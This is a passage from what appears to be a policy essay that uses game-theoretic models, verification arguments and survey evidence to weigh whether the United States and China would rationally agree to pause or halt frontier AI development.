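Company statements show that some developers want matched restraint. They don't show that a government thinking only of itself would choose it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a mathematical model to find out when it would. Two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The model has these main quantities:

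- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of the system. It falls on both states, whichever of them built it. *C* = 2 means a disaster twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- *s*, the safety level, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner runs a 15% risk of catastrophe.
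- σ (sigma) measures uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas one of the two states always wins, though, so it really works as doubt about who will.

A state that races gains speed by taking less care. Against a pausing rival, its odds of winning are multiplied by *e* raised to the power *B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ σ. With *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, *B* is 0.75 and the factor is about 2.12. Two equally capable states have even chances if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins 68% of the time and the pausing state 32%.

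A state's expected value is then:

chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

Here *s′* is the rival's safety level. Take *W* = 1 and *C* = 1.5. A state that races while its rival pauses expects 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5), or 0.42. If it had paused as well it would expect 0.5, an even chance of a safe win, so it should pause. Working out every case for three values of *C* gives this table for *W* = 1:

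| *C* | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

At *C* = 0.5 a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both end up with 0.35 when they could have had 0.50. At 1.5 each should copy the other. At 3.5 each should pause even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues found the points where the best choice changes. For equally capable states, a state should pause if its rival pauses when

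*C* ≥ ½ × *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival when

*C* ≥ ½ × *sW* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) − 1

With the numbers above, a state should match a rival's pause once *C* passes about 0.76, and should pause alone once *C* passes about 2.16. If one state is ahead, the leader and the follower have different thresholds.

Roussel and colleagues named the four possible results. In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome, as at *C* = 0.5. In Trust, where *C* is between 0.76 and 2.16 here, a matched pause and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, above 2.16, both pause without assurance. Subversion can arise only when one state is ahead. The leader is confident enough to pause, and the follower races because it sees its one chance to overtake.

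If *W* is 0.7 instead, a state that loses safely keeps 0.3 of what a winner gets, and the thresholds fall to about 0.23 for matching a pause and 1.22 for pausing alone. When *W* is below about 0.57, a state should match a pause even if losing control did no harm beyond the lost prize, because racing forfeits 15% of its wins. Less uncertainty raises the thresholds, to about 1.6 and 8.9 at σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, because a burst of speed is then much more likely to decide the contest.

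A pause can be stable even in a winner-takes-all contest, because losing control of a superintelligence would impose what economists would call a public cost. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains that a nuclear warhead mainly harms the enemy it is aimed at, but an out-of-control superintelligence threatens its maker as much as anyone else. A state therefore has a selfish reason to fear winning the race.

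The thresholds themselves deserve less confidence because the model treats a pause as slower, more careful development rather than renunciation. A pausing state keeps a 32% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and if both states pause, one of them still reaches it safely. The model therefore leaves out the loss of 20 that each state takes in a matched halt in the basic table, which makes restraint look like a smaller loss than a lasting renunciation would be.

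The thresholds also depend on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues based that figure on surveys in which many AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to very bad outcomes, though they note that median forecasts of extinction are often nearer 5%. In their formulas a less reckless race is also slower, so cutting the risk to 5% only moves the thresholds to about 1.2 and 1.7. But if a state really stopped, a rival that carried on would gain more than a small edge. If racing carried a 5% risk and still roughly doubled the odds of winning, the thresholds would be about 4.3 and 9.6. The model is therefore unlikely to persuade people who think racing is both fairly safe and very effective.

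Governments also act on the danger as they perceive it, and Roussel and colleagues argued that governments increasingly recognize it. They cited expert warnings, polls and official steps such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which weakens the example. Events since then have supported their argument more among companies than among governments.

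### Checking on a rival, and the price of it

The obvious objection is still that states may cheat. A state that would gain 85 by breaking a promise is unlikely to keep it out of goodwill, and the other side knows this. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired an international risk group on money laundering, argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. She didn't think perfect verification was possible, but she wanted cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement would be the better choice.

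She also proposed that the two countries agree on warning signs rather than a permanent speed limit. They would name the signs in advance, such as a jump in how much AI research AI does by itself, and promise to slow particular work when those signs appeared. Governments would then have to hold back only when the danger was visible, though they might argue about whether a sign had appeared.

Altman made a related request at the United Nations for common standards for testing AI, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had set out shared measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Keohane thought institutions served a similar purpose. Amodei's first step, placing independent evaluators inside companies,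 would supply some of the evidence. Wagman objected that these evaluators solve the problem within a laboratory but still leave Washington unable to see whether Beijing is complying.

Inspection carries its own risks. According to Katzke and Futerman, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom limit expensive weapons because an inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. For example, an inspector who counts missiles may also learn where they are. If no inspection meets both conditions, a state may prefer the arms race.

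The loss from inspections can be entered directly in the table. At *d* = 15, if inspections leak no secrets, a state could accept a chance of being cheated of 10 ÷ 95, or about one in ten. If they leak secrets worth 4, it can accept only 6 ÷ 95, about 6%. If they leak secrets worth 10, it should not sign, however honest the rival is. At *d* = 60, a race leaves each state at −100 and a cheated state ends up at −140, so a state could accept a 57% chance of being cheated even if inspections leaked secrets worth 20. Fear of the shared danger therefore makes governments more tolerant of both cheating and spying.

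Whether AI can be inspected easily is less clear. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in another paper that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and when the technology is not integrated into the wider economy. Katzke and Futerman accepted that AI in general meets neither condition, but thought a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and that were separate from ordinary business. They added that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

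By late 2026 the separation looks doubtful. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worry most about AI doing AI research, which companies carry out while building the products they sell. Satellites can show that a data centre is large and busy, but not whether its machines are serving customers or being used to develop a successor. To find out, inspectors would have to look at the software, which is what a rival would most like to steal. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that satellites would catch a new national superintelligence project, but the existing programmes are commercial and harder to check.

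### Why patience can delay a deal

James Fearon, an American political scientist, raised a different difficulty in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Axelrod's argument concerns whether states keep an agreement, but they must first settle on its terms, and usually several sets of terms would work. Fearon argued that a state that cares a great deal about the future will keep its promises but will also hold out longer for favourable terms, because it expects to live with them for a long time.

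Suppose two states are choosing between two versions of a halt, and each gets 5 a year under the version it prefers and 0 under the other. Until they agree on one, both race, and at *d* = 15 each gets −10 a year. A government that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's is just patient enough to keep the agreement if cheating takes a year to discover. That government would also be willing to race for nearly four years if it expected the rival to give way in the end. At 98%, it would be willing to race for about 20 years. If both sides reason this way, neither gives way, and the race continues although both want it to end.

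Washington and Beijing have plenty of issues on which to hold out for better terms. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and China is unlikely to treat those controls as a side issue in a permanent settlement. A renewable pause of a year or two would give both sides less reason to fight over each term. It would also weaken the threat that deters cheating, since a government that expects the pause to lapse has less to lose by resuming development early.

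## The view that most of AI's value does not depend on rivals

In the basic table, each state loses only 20 from a matched halt, because four-fifths of frontier AI's value there comes from being ahead. People who expect AI mainly to bring better medicine, faster science and higher output reject that split. A new drug that cures a patient in Ohio helps her just as much if a hospital in Chengdu has it too. A country that renounces frontier AI loses such benefits whatever its rivals do.

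The same reasoning makes a rival's progress less alarming, because discoveries cross borders. Since 2022, researchers anywhere have had free access to some 200 million protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American developers but also said Americans would benefit from its efficiency, as Brundage and Werner (2025) point out in *America First Meets Safety First*.

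Opponents of a halt often argue both that AI will transform medicine and that China must not develop it first. These arguments are compatible, but each weakens the other, because the larger the share of AI's value that a country would get no matter who leads, the smaller the share it can lose by coming second.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *Consumption Externalities and Social Services* explains that he meant things so scarce that only the wealthiest people can have them, however much national income grows. The only house with a view of a lake is an example. First place in AI is positional in this sense, because two countries can't both be first, no matter how much the technology improves.

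The American economist Robert Frank uses the term more broadly, for any good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) describes two imaginary choices. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Frank concludes that housing is positional and holiday time is not.

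Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), gives a rough idea of how much concern for rank, k, these choices require. The smaller house is preferred when 3,000 + 1,000k > 4,000 − 2,000k, so k must be above 1/3. The longer holiday is preferred when 4 − 2k > 2 + k, so k must be below 2/3. Someone with a k of 0.5 would therefore make both popular choices while caring equally about rank in each. Frank's two examples don't by themselves prove that people care more about rank for some goods than for others, and surveys with similar questions about many goods are better evidence.

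When one family builds a bigger house, it makes its neighbours' houses relatively smaller, and the neighbours bear that effect. Frank calls this a positional externality and compares it to pollution. Families that fail to keep up with local spending on housing may have to send their children to below-average schools, so he doesn't attribute the externality mainly to envy. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict.

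Frank applies the same reasoning to rival nations that divide their budgets between weapons and consumption. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, but a country with fewer weapons may lose its independence. Each therefore spends more on weapons than it would if both could hold back, and neither ends up safer. Frank adds that this happens only because rank matters more in weapons than in consumption. If rank mattered equally in both, the discomfort of consuming less than the rival would cancel the appeal of having more weapons.

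On this theory, competing governments will invest too much in the uses of AI where rank matters most and too little in the others. Matched cuts in the competitive uses would then leave both sides better off, but extending those cuts to all uses would also lose benefits that nobody was competing over.

### Separating the shares

A state can separate the two kinds of value by asking, for each use of AI, how much of the value it would lose if every rival gained the same capability. That part is positional value, and the rest is absolute value.

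| Use of AI | What the state loses if every rival has it too | Positional share |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Some profit from selling treatments | Low |
| Economic growth | Some economic weight next to its rivals | Mixed, mostly low |
| Market share | All that it had won from them | High |
| Export revenue | Sales to buyers who now have other suppliers | Mixed, mostly high |
| Technical standards | The advantage of having written them | Mixed |
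| Prestige | Nearly all of it | High |
| Cyber defence | Its window into rivals' networks | Mixed |
| Weapons | Its edge in a war | High |

Growth is the most important mixed case because much of AI's promised value comes from it. If two economies each grow by an extra 10%, households in both are still better off. But output also pays for armies, so a government may mind losing the 10% lead it would have had if only its own economy had grown faster. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) cites Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield's finding that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them. This suggests that governments care about a trading partner's wealth mainly when that partner might become an enemy.

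A seller can gain market share only if other sellers lose it, but buyers gain from competition. On the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House adviser on technology, said that American companies were privately choosing Chinese open models because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. Each such choice saves money for one American company and takes revenue from another.

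Standards and cyber defence are also hard to classify as relative or absolute gains. A country gains from writing a standard that favours its own manufacturers, but it also gains from having a common standard, whoever wrote it. If two rivals both used AI to repair the flaws in their software, each would find it harder to spy on the other, but its own hospitals and power grids would be safer from criminals. But the same skill at finding flaws can be used for attack as well as repair.

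*How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) estimated such shares, called the "degree of positionality", for ordinary goods and found that most are mixed. People cared somewhat about rank even for holidays and insurance, and about absolute consumption even for cars and houses. For frontier AI, the degree of positionality is *p* ÷ (*a* + *p*), or 80% in the basic table.

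Two people can agree on the positional share of every use of AI and still disagree about the overall share, because they weight the uses differently. Suppose both put the positional share at 5% for health, 15% for growth, 80% for trade, 50% for cyber defence and 95% for weapons. Out of a total value of 100, the first assigns 25 to health, 45 to growth and 10 to each of the others. For her, *p* is about 30 and about 70 would be lost in a matched halt. The second assigns 60 to weapons, 15 each to growth and cyber defence, and 5 each to health and trade. For him, *p* is 71 and 29 would be lost. Most of the disagreement between this view and the realists is probably about those weights, which depend on how far AI can be converted into military power.

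### The basic table with the numbers reversed

Suppose now that *a* is 80 and *p* is 20, so that most of frontier AI's value is absolute:

| | Rival develops | Rival renounces |
|---|---|---|
| **State develops** | 80 | 100 |
| **State renounces** | −20 | 0 |

A state that forgoes frontier AI alone falls from 80 to −20, a loss of 100, as before. If its rival forgoes it too, the state falls from 80 to 0, a loss of 80 instead of the earlier 20. The rival's restraint therefore offsets only 20 of the 100 lost, down from 80.

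A halt is then justified only if the shared danger is much greater. If each programme has an expected harm of *d*, a race is worth 80 − 2*d* to each side, and a matched halt is better only when *d* is above 40, compared with 10 in the original table. People who think AI is mostly an absolute good and people who think it is mostly positional can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to stop.

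The formula also leaves out what a state gains from its rival's discoveries. Let *b* be the benefit that one state gets from the other's programme. A state that stops alone still loses *a* + *p*, because it keeps *b* whether or not it stops. If both stop, it now loses *a* + *b*, because the rival's discoveries stop too. When *b* is 10, a state loses 90 if both stop. When *b* is 30, it loses 110, which is more than it would lose by stopping alone.

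A state therefore gives up less by stopping jointly than by stopping alone only if the rival's programme harms that state more than it helps, leaving aside the shared danger. This is likely between the United States and China, given how each government talks about the other, but much less likely between the United States and Canada.

### What the figures show so far

The best-known estimate of AI's benefits to date is of its effect on American output. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, simulated this effect using the Federal Reserve's main economic model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He found that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

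The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Spending on data centres had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. Furman's estimate covers only demand, meaning spending by companies and shareholders. It leaves out any gain in productivity, which a country would most regret forgoing. A country could get a similar boost by building almost anything with the same money, so the 0.3% is a poor measure of the AI's value.

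Productivity is harder to measure. In July, Furman estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total to American productivity growth since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they reported that AI use was growing fast but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all, and they attributed the recent rise in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. One productivity measure that corrects for how hard firms work their staff and machines rose only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

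Some uses have clearer results. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Better storm warnings are about as close to a purely absolute gain as AI has produced, since a coastal town loses nothing when other countries can predict storms equally well.

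These figures are a poor guide to what a state would lose from a halt, because renouncing frontier AI means giving up systems that nobody has built yet. Furman forecasts that American productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley expect. Even so, an extra point a year would make the economy about 10% larger after a decade, so forgoing it would be a large loss.

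But a halt would not forfeit all of it. Furman also said that people are using only a small part of what today's models could do even if they never improved. He guessed that perhaps one firm in ten had worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most had not adopted it at scale. If he is right, a good part of the next decade's growth would come from the spread of existing systems, and *a* would be smaller in the early years of a halt than later. A pause of a year or two would then forfeit less per year than a permanent renunciation.

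### Spreading a technology or inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to worry less about who builds the best system first. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines why some countries pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions. The usual explanation, he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, is that they pioneered a few leading industries, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. Ding thinks they pulled ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in nearly every industry, across their whole economy.

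Late in the nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the American success in spreading machine tools and training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Spreading a technology this way takes decades, and a country can do it with machines that someone else invented. In the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang 2025), Ding emphasised education and training that widen the pool of people able to use a technology.

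Chinese policy partly fits the argument. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described Chinese officials as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They want AI in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices, and care less than American laboratories do about being first to human-level AI. But Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI through its economy, and according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he finds China weaker at this than most people suppose.

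Ding's argument supports the absolute view only in part. It gives good reason to think that a rival's three-month lead in models matters little to long-run growth. But he is asking which great power will come out ahead, which is still a question about relative gains. A reader who accepts his whole argument might conclude that countries should compete over using AI in industry instead of over developing models.

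The importance of diffusion also weakens the claim that a halt would be very expensive. If countries grow rich mainly by spreading a technology, they can keep doing so after the frontier stops moving. British factories did not need a better steam engine every year to get more out of the ones they had. Anyone who claims both that diffusion matters most and that a frontier halt would be ruinous has to explain why the systems already available are not worth spreading, or why future ones will be so much better that the comparison with steam fails. The second reply is serious, because a system that could do most scientific work by itself might change an economy without decades of training and reorganisation.

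### Whether people care about rank

If people cared only about their own gains, governments that answer to them would have less reason to care about *p*. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested whether people do in *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. For a range of goods, respondents chose between having more in absolute terms and having more than other people. One question asked whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income, which in Grieco's formula requires a k above 0.4.

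People cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence and least in holiday time. In a second survey in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional items, which supports treating medicine as an absolute gain. But Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* reports that respondents made more positional choices about public goods than about private ones, and much of what a state would get from AI is public. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, found mostly similar results in France. Critics answer that such choices are hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people pursue real income, not rank, when they make real decisions.

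Political scientists have run similar tests on trade. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, whether they would support an agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. People were more willing to accept the deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Because only the country varied and the gains stayed the same, this shows that the partner's identity matters but doesn't measure how much the gap in gains matters.

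*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim, 2017) reports a survey experiment on a national sample that held the American gain from a policy constant and varied the partner country's. Some respondents were told that the policy would create jobs in the partner country, and others that it would destroy jobs there. Across the full sample this made no difference, and people supported the policy as long as it brought American jobs. Those who believed that one country's jobs come at another's expense, or who liked social hierarchies, were less supportive of a policy that also helped the partner.

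Yeung and Quek thought two motives might have cancelled out in that result, since some people want to beat a partner and others don't want to hurt it. In August 2018, during the trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans and separated the two motives. Respondents rated a policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

- **Both countries gain.** Support for lifting limits on Chinese imports averaged 4.40. Among people who also learned that China would gain significantly more, it was 3.69. For an unnamed country the fall was smaller, from 4.89 to 4.59, and could have been chance.
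- **The partner loses.** Support for imposing limits on Chinese imports averaged 3.39. Among people who also learned that China's losses would exceed America's gains, it fell to 2.82.

In the first case people disliked the gap, more so when the partner was China. But average support for the unequal deal stayed above the midpoint of 3, which Grieco's written rule doesn't predict. In the second case a larger American lead made the policy less popular, so respondents did not simply want to be as far ahead of China as possible.

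*How Much Is One American Worth*, by the political scientists Mutz and Lee, reports survey experiments in the United States and Canada. For Canadians, about ten new jobs abroad made up for one lost at home, according to Political Science Now. Americans preferred a policy that gained one American job for every 1,000 lost abroad to one that lost one American job for every 1,000 gained abroad. This is strong evidence of indifference to foreigners but weak evidence of a wish to outrank them, because someone who counted only American jobs and had a k of 0 would make the same choice. Imas and a co-author (2025) provide clearer evidence of that wish. They proposed that a desire for dominance leads people to support tariffs that cut their own country's consumption as well as the partner's, and two survey experiments supported their model.

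None of these studies tested governments. Their subjects faced no danger of attack, the reason realists give for caring about rank, and they answered questions about salaries or imports, not a technology with military uses. Still, the results show that concern for rank varies with the good and the rival, so a single k for all of a state's dealings is a poor assumption.

There is less evidence about officials. *The Damocles Delusion* examined how they perceive threats, which is related to caring about relative gains but not the same. Members of the Russian elite who thought Russia more powerful tended to see more threat from abroad, and American documents from the Cold War showed a similar pattern. This counts against Lieshout's prediction that a state worries less when it is far ahead. If the pattern holds for AI, a state that extends its lead may become more suspicious of its rival, even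 as it has less to lose.

### Giving up some uses and keeping others

If only some of AI's value depends on rivals, the obvious compromise is for rivals to give up the competitive uses together and keep the rest. Under this partial renunciation, AI for medicine and weather forecasting would continue, while military systems and the most dangerous capabilities would stop at an agreed limit.

Suppose *a* is 80, *p* is 20 and each programme creates a shared danger of 15. A race is then worth 80 − 30 = 50 to each state, and a full matched halt is worth 0. A partial halt that kept three-quarters of the absolute value, or 60, would beat the race only if the remaining danger from each programme were below 5. The two states would therefore have to remove more than two-thirds of the danger while giving up a quarter of the benefit.

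Renouncing frontier AI while keeping AI's benefits is easiest where the useful systems are specialised. Weather models and AlphaFold can't write malicious software, so a limit on the most capable general-purpose systems need not cover them. Some of the clearest absolute benefits of AI so far would therefore survive a frontier halt. This will do little to reassure people who expect the largest gains to come from general systems that can plan and run research by themselves.

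The line is much harder to draw for general-purpose systems. Brundage and Werner argue that competition and cooperation over AI are hard to separate because AI has both civilian and military uses and because a single event often affects both a country's standing and everyone's welfare. An AI agent that repairs a hospital's software needs to understand how someone might break into it. A developer can train a model to refuse to attack, as Moonshot did when it reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a government with access to the model could undo this with further training.

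Specialised systems are not always safe either. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed the part of their drug-design model that steered it away from toxic molecules, leaving its knowledge of chemistry unchanged. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

An agreement could instead restrict what states do with their systems, as the leaders' understanding on military decisions does. But a state that keeps a powerful general system for its hospitals can switch it to espionage within hours, and satellites would not detect the change. The state would then gain the positional 20 without building anything new. Brundage and Werner, who think a balance is possible, suggest tracking the use of computing power to check commitments. That would show how much computing power a rival uses, but not what it uses it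 for.

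## The view that a mutual halt favours the leader

A matched halt preserves whatever gap exists when it begins. If the United States and China both stopped developing frontier AI today, American systems would stay ahead for as long as the halt lasted, and China would be promising to remain behind. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start from this problem in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), arguing that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

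Chinese commentators said much the same about the September calls to pace the frontier. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Chinese progress had made American companies nervous, and that each wanted the others to slow down while it kept running (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes a University of Hong Kong professor who called Amodei's essay an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". Amodei's company, Anthropic, had given them some grounds for suspicion in May, when its *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

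### What each side expects from the race

In this example, *a* is still 20 and *p* is still 80, and the leader is now at level 0.5 and the follower at 0.35. If a race would take them to 1.0 and 0.7, the leader would end with 20 × 1 + 80 × 0.3 = 44 and the follower with 20 × 0.7 − 80 × 0.3 = −10. The table compares this with other outcomes.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Race ends at 1.0 and 0.7** | 44 | −10 |
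| **Race ends at 1.0 and 1.0** | 20 | 20 |
| **Both halt at today's 0.5 and 0.35** | 22 | −5 |
| **Both return to the same earlier limit** | 0 | 0 |

If the race would end with the leader at 1.0 and the follower at 0.7, a halt at today's levels leaves the leader 22 worse off and the follower 5 better off, because it stops the gap from doubling. Full renunciation, which returns both to the same limit, helps the follower more, with a gain of 10 against a loss of 44 for the leader. On these figures, a mutual halt favours the follower rather than the leader.

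The complaint makes sense for a follower that expects to catch up. Such a follower values the race at 20 and the halt at −5, so it loses 25 by halting. A leader that also expects the follower to catch up gains 2 from the halt, since it keeps a lead it expected to lose. The Hong Kong professor saw this motive in Amodei's essay.

With no shared danger, the follower is better off halting if it expects to finish the race below 0.75, and the leader is better off halting only if it expects the follower to finish above 0.975. No single forecast makes a halt better for both. The two governments may also have different forecasts. If Beijing expects to draw level and Washington expects to keep its lead, then by their own forecasts a halt would leave Beijing 25 worse off and Washington 22 worse off, and each can sincerely believe that it favours the other.

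A large enough shared danger changes this. At an expected harm of 15 from each programme, a race that ends level is again worth −10 to each side. If a halt removes that harm, the follower should sign, since −5 is better than −10. But the follower gains only 5, while the leader gains 32. A slight doubt about the danger would wipe out the follower's gain. The follower also has a strong reason to hold out for better terms, as Fearon's argument about patient bargainers implies.

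Much therefore depends on whether China will catch up. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who fear pacing would let China win misjudge Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than they did. The main reason to agree with him is China's low output of AI chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* put a year's output of Huawei's newest AI chips at less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produced. If China is not going to catch up, Beijing would gain from a halt that it now regards as a trap. An American negotiator would struggle to make that case, because it would mean telling Beijing that China will lose without a halt.

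The shortage of chips also makes a halt less equal than it looks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He favours pacing in which companies limit their research but keep deploying AI. He estimates that the United States could then spend twice as much computing power on research as China does, widen its lead, and still have plenty left for safety work. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, in offices or in the armed forces. An agreement that limits only the quality of models would not reduce that advantage. Parrack was writing to reassure Americans, but his figures would also support Ma's argument.

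### What Beijing has asked for

Beijing has not published terms for a halt. The nearest thing to them is a commentary the state broadcaster published before the September talks on Yuyuantantian, a social media account that often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The broadcaster insisted that all the participants jointly draw the line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", and described the American idea of control as an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined.

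By that standard, a limit is legitimate if it removes a danger but not if it protects a lead. But one limit can do both. A ceiling on the size of training runs may prevent a dangerous system, and it also stops the follower from training a system that would have matched the leader's. The Center for American Progress nevertheless recommended adopting the Chinese phrase and agreeing on a narrow definition of a genuine security threat, which the two governments could widen later. It conceded that either side could always find a way to reject a definition.

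China's other condition, that American rules also bind American companies, may be easier to meet. The Center for American Progress pointed out that Washington had restricted the release of several American models in 2026 while exempting Chinese open models from its licensing arrangements.

In his Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recounts a blunter version of the follower's worry. At a meeting in Beijing, he remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The reply is weak as history, since economic failures did far more than arms treaties to bring down the Soviet Union. It is also a single remark by someone Beall doesn't name. But it suggests why a stable, well-managed rivalry might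 not reassure a follower, which could keep every agreement and still lose. The worry didn't stop Beall's counterparts from wanting to talk, since they also asked him to shift the conversation from competition to managed risk.

### Why the leader pauses first in the Roussel model

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races or pauses, and *C* is the cost of losing control. The leader is the more willing of the two to pause. The thresholds for unequal states are the same as those for equal states, except that the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice replaces the fraction ½.

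Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning when both race or both pause, and keep the earlier settings, in which the winner takes everything, σ is 0.2 and a racing winner runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. The thresholds are then:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches a rival's pause when *C* is above** | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| **Pauses even if the rival races when *C* is above** | 0.90 | 3.43 |

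A state that races while its rival pauses takes some of the rival's chance of winning. The leader gains less this way because the follower has a smaller chance to take. Racing raises the leader's chance from 70% to 83% and the follower's from 30% to 48%. The leader also has more to lose from the 15% chance of catastrophe, because it is more likely to win.

When *C* is between 0.90 and 1.46, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. At *C* = 1.2, for example, the follower expects 0.32 from racing against a paused leader and 0.30 from pausing too. The leader knows this but still pauses, because it expects 0.44 from pausing and 0.42 from racing. Above 1.46, both pause. Between equal rivals, a race would still be stable up to 2.16, because neither state can be sure what the other will do. A clear lead removes that uncertainty, so the only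 remaining obstacle to a mutual pause is the follower's temptation to race.

This seems to contradict the table, where the leader loses 22 from a halt at today's levels and 44 from full renunciation, but the two calculations describe different kinds of restraint. In the model, a pause only slows development, so somebody still wins eventually. The leader has a 70% chance of winning whether both sides race or both pause, so a matched pause preserves its lead while removing the risk of catastrophe. In the table, a halt ends the contest, and the leader gives up everything its lead would have brought. A leader could reasonably welcome the pause and refuse the halt, and a follower could do the opposite.

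A leader can't pause alone for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and finds that it overtakes a paused leader after about 12 months. This result depends heavily on the model's settings, which already assume that the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Still, it shows how a leader might think of its advantage as time it can spend on safety.

### The Baruch Plan

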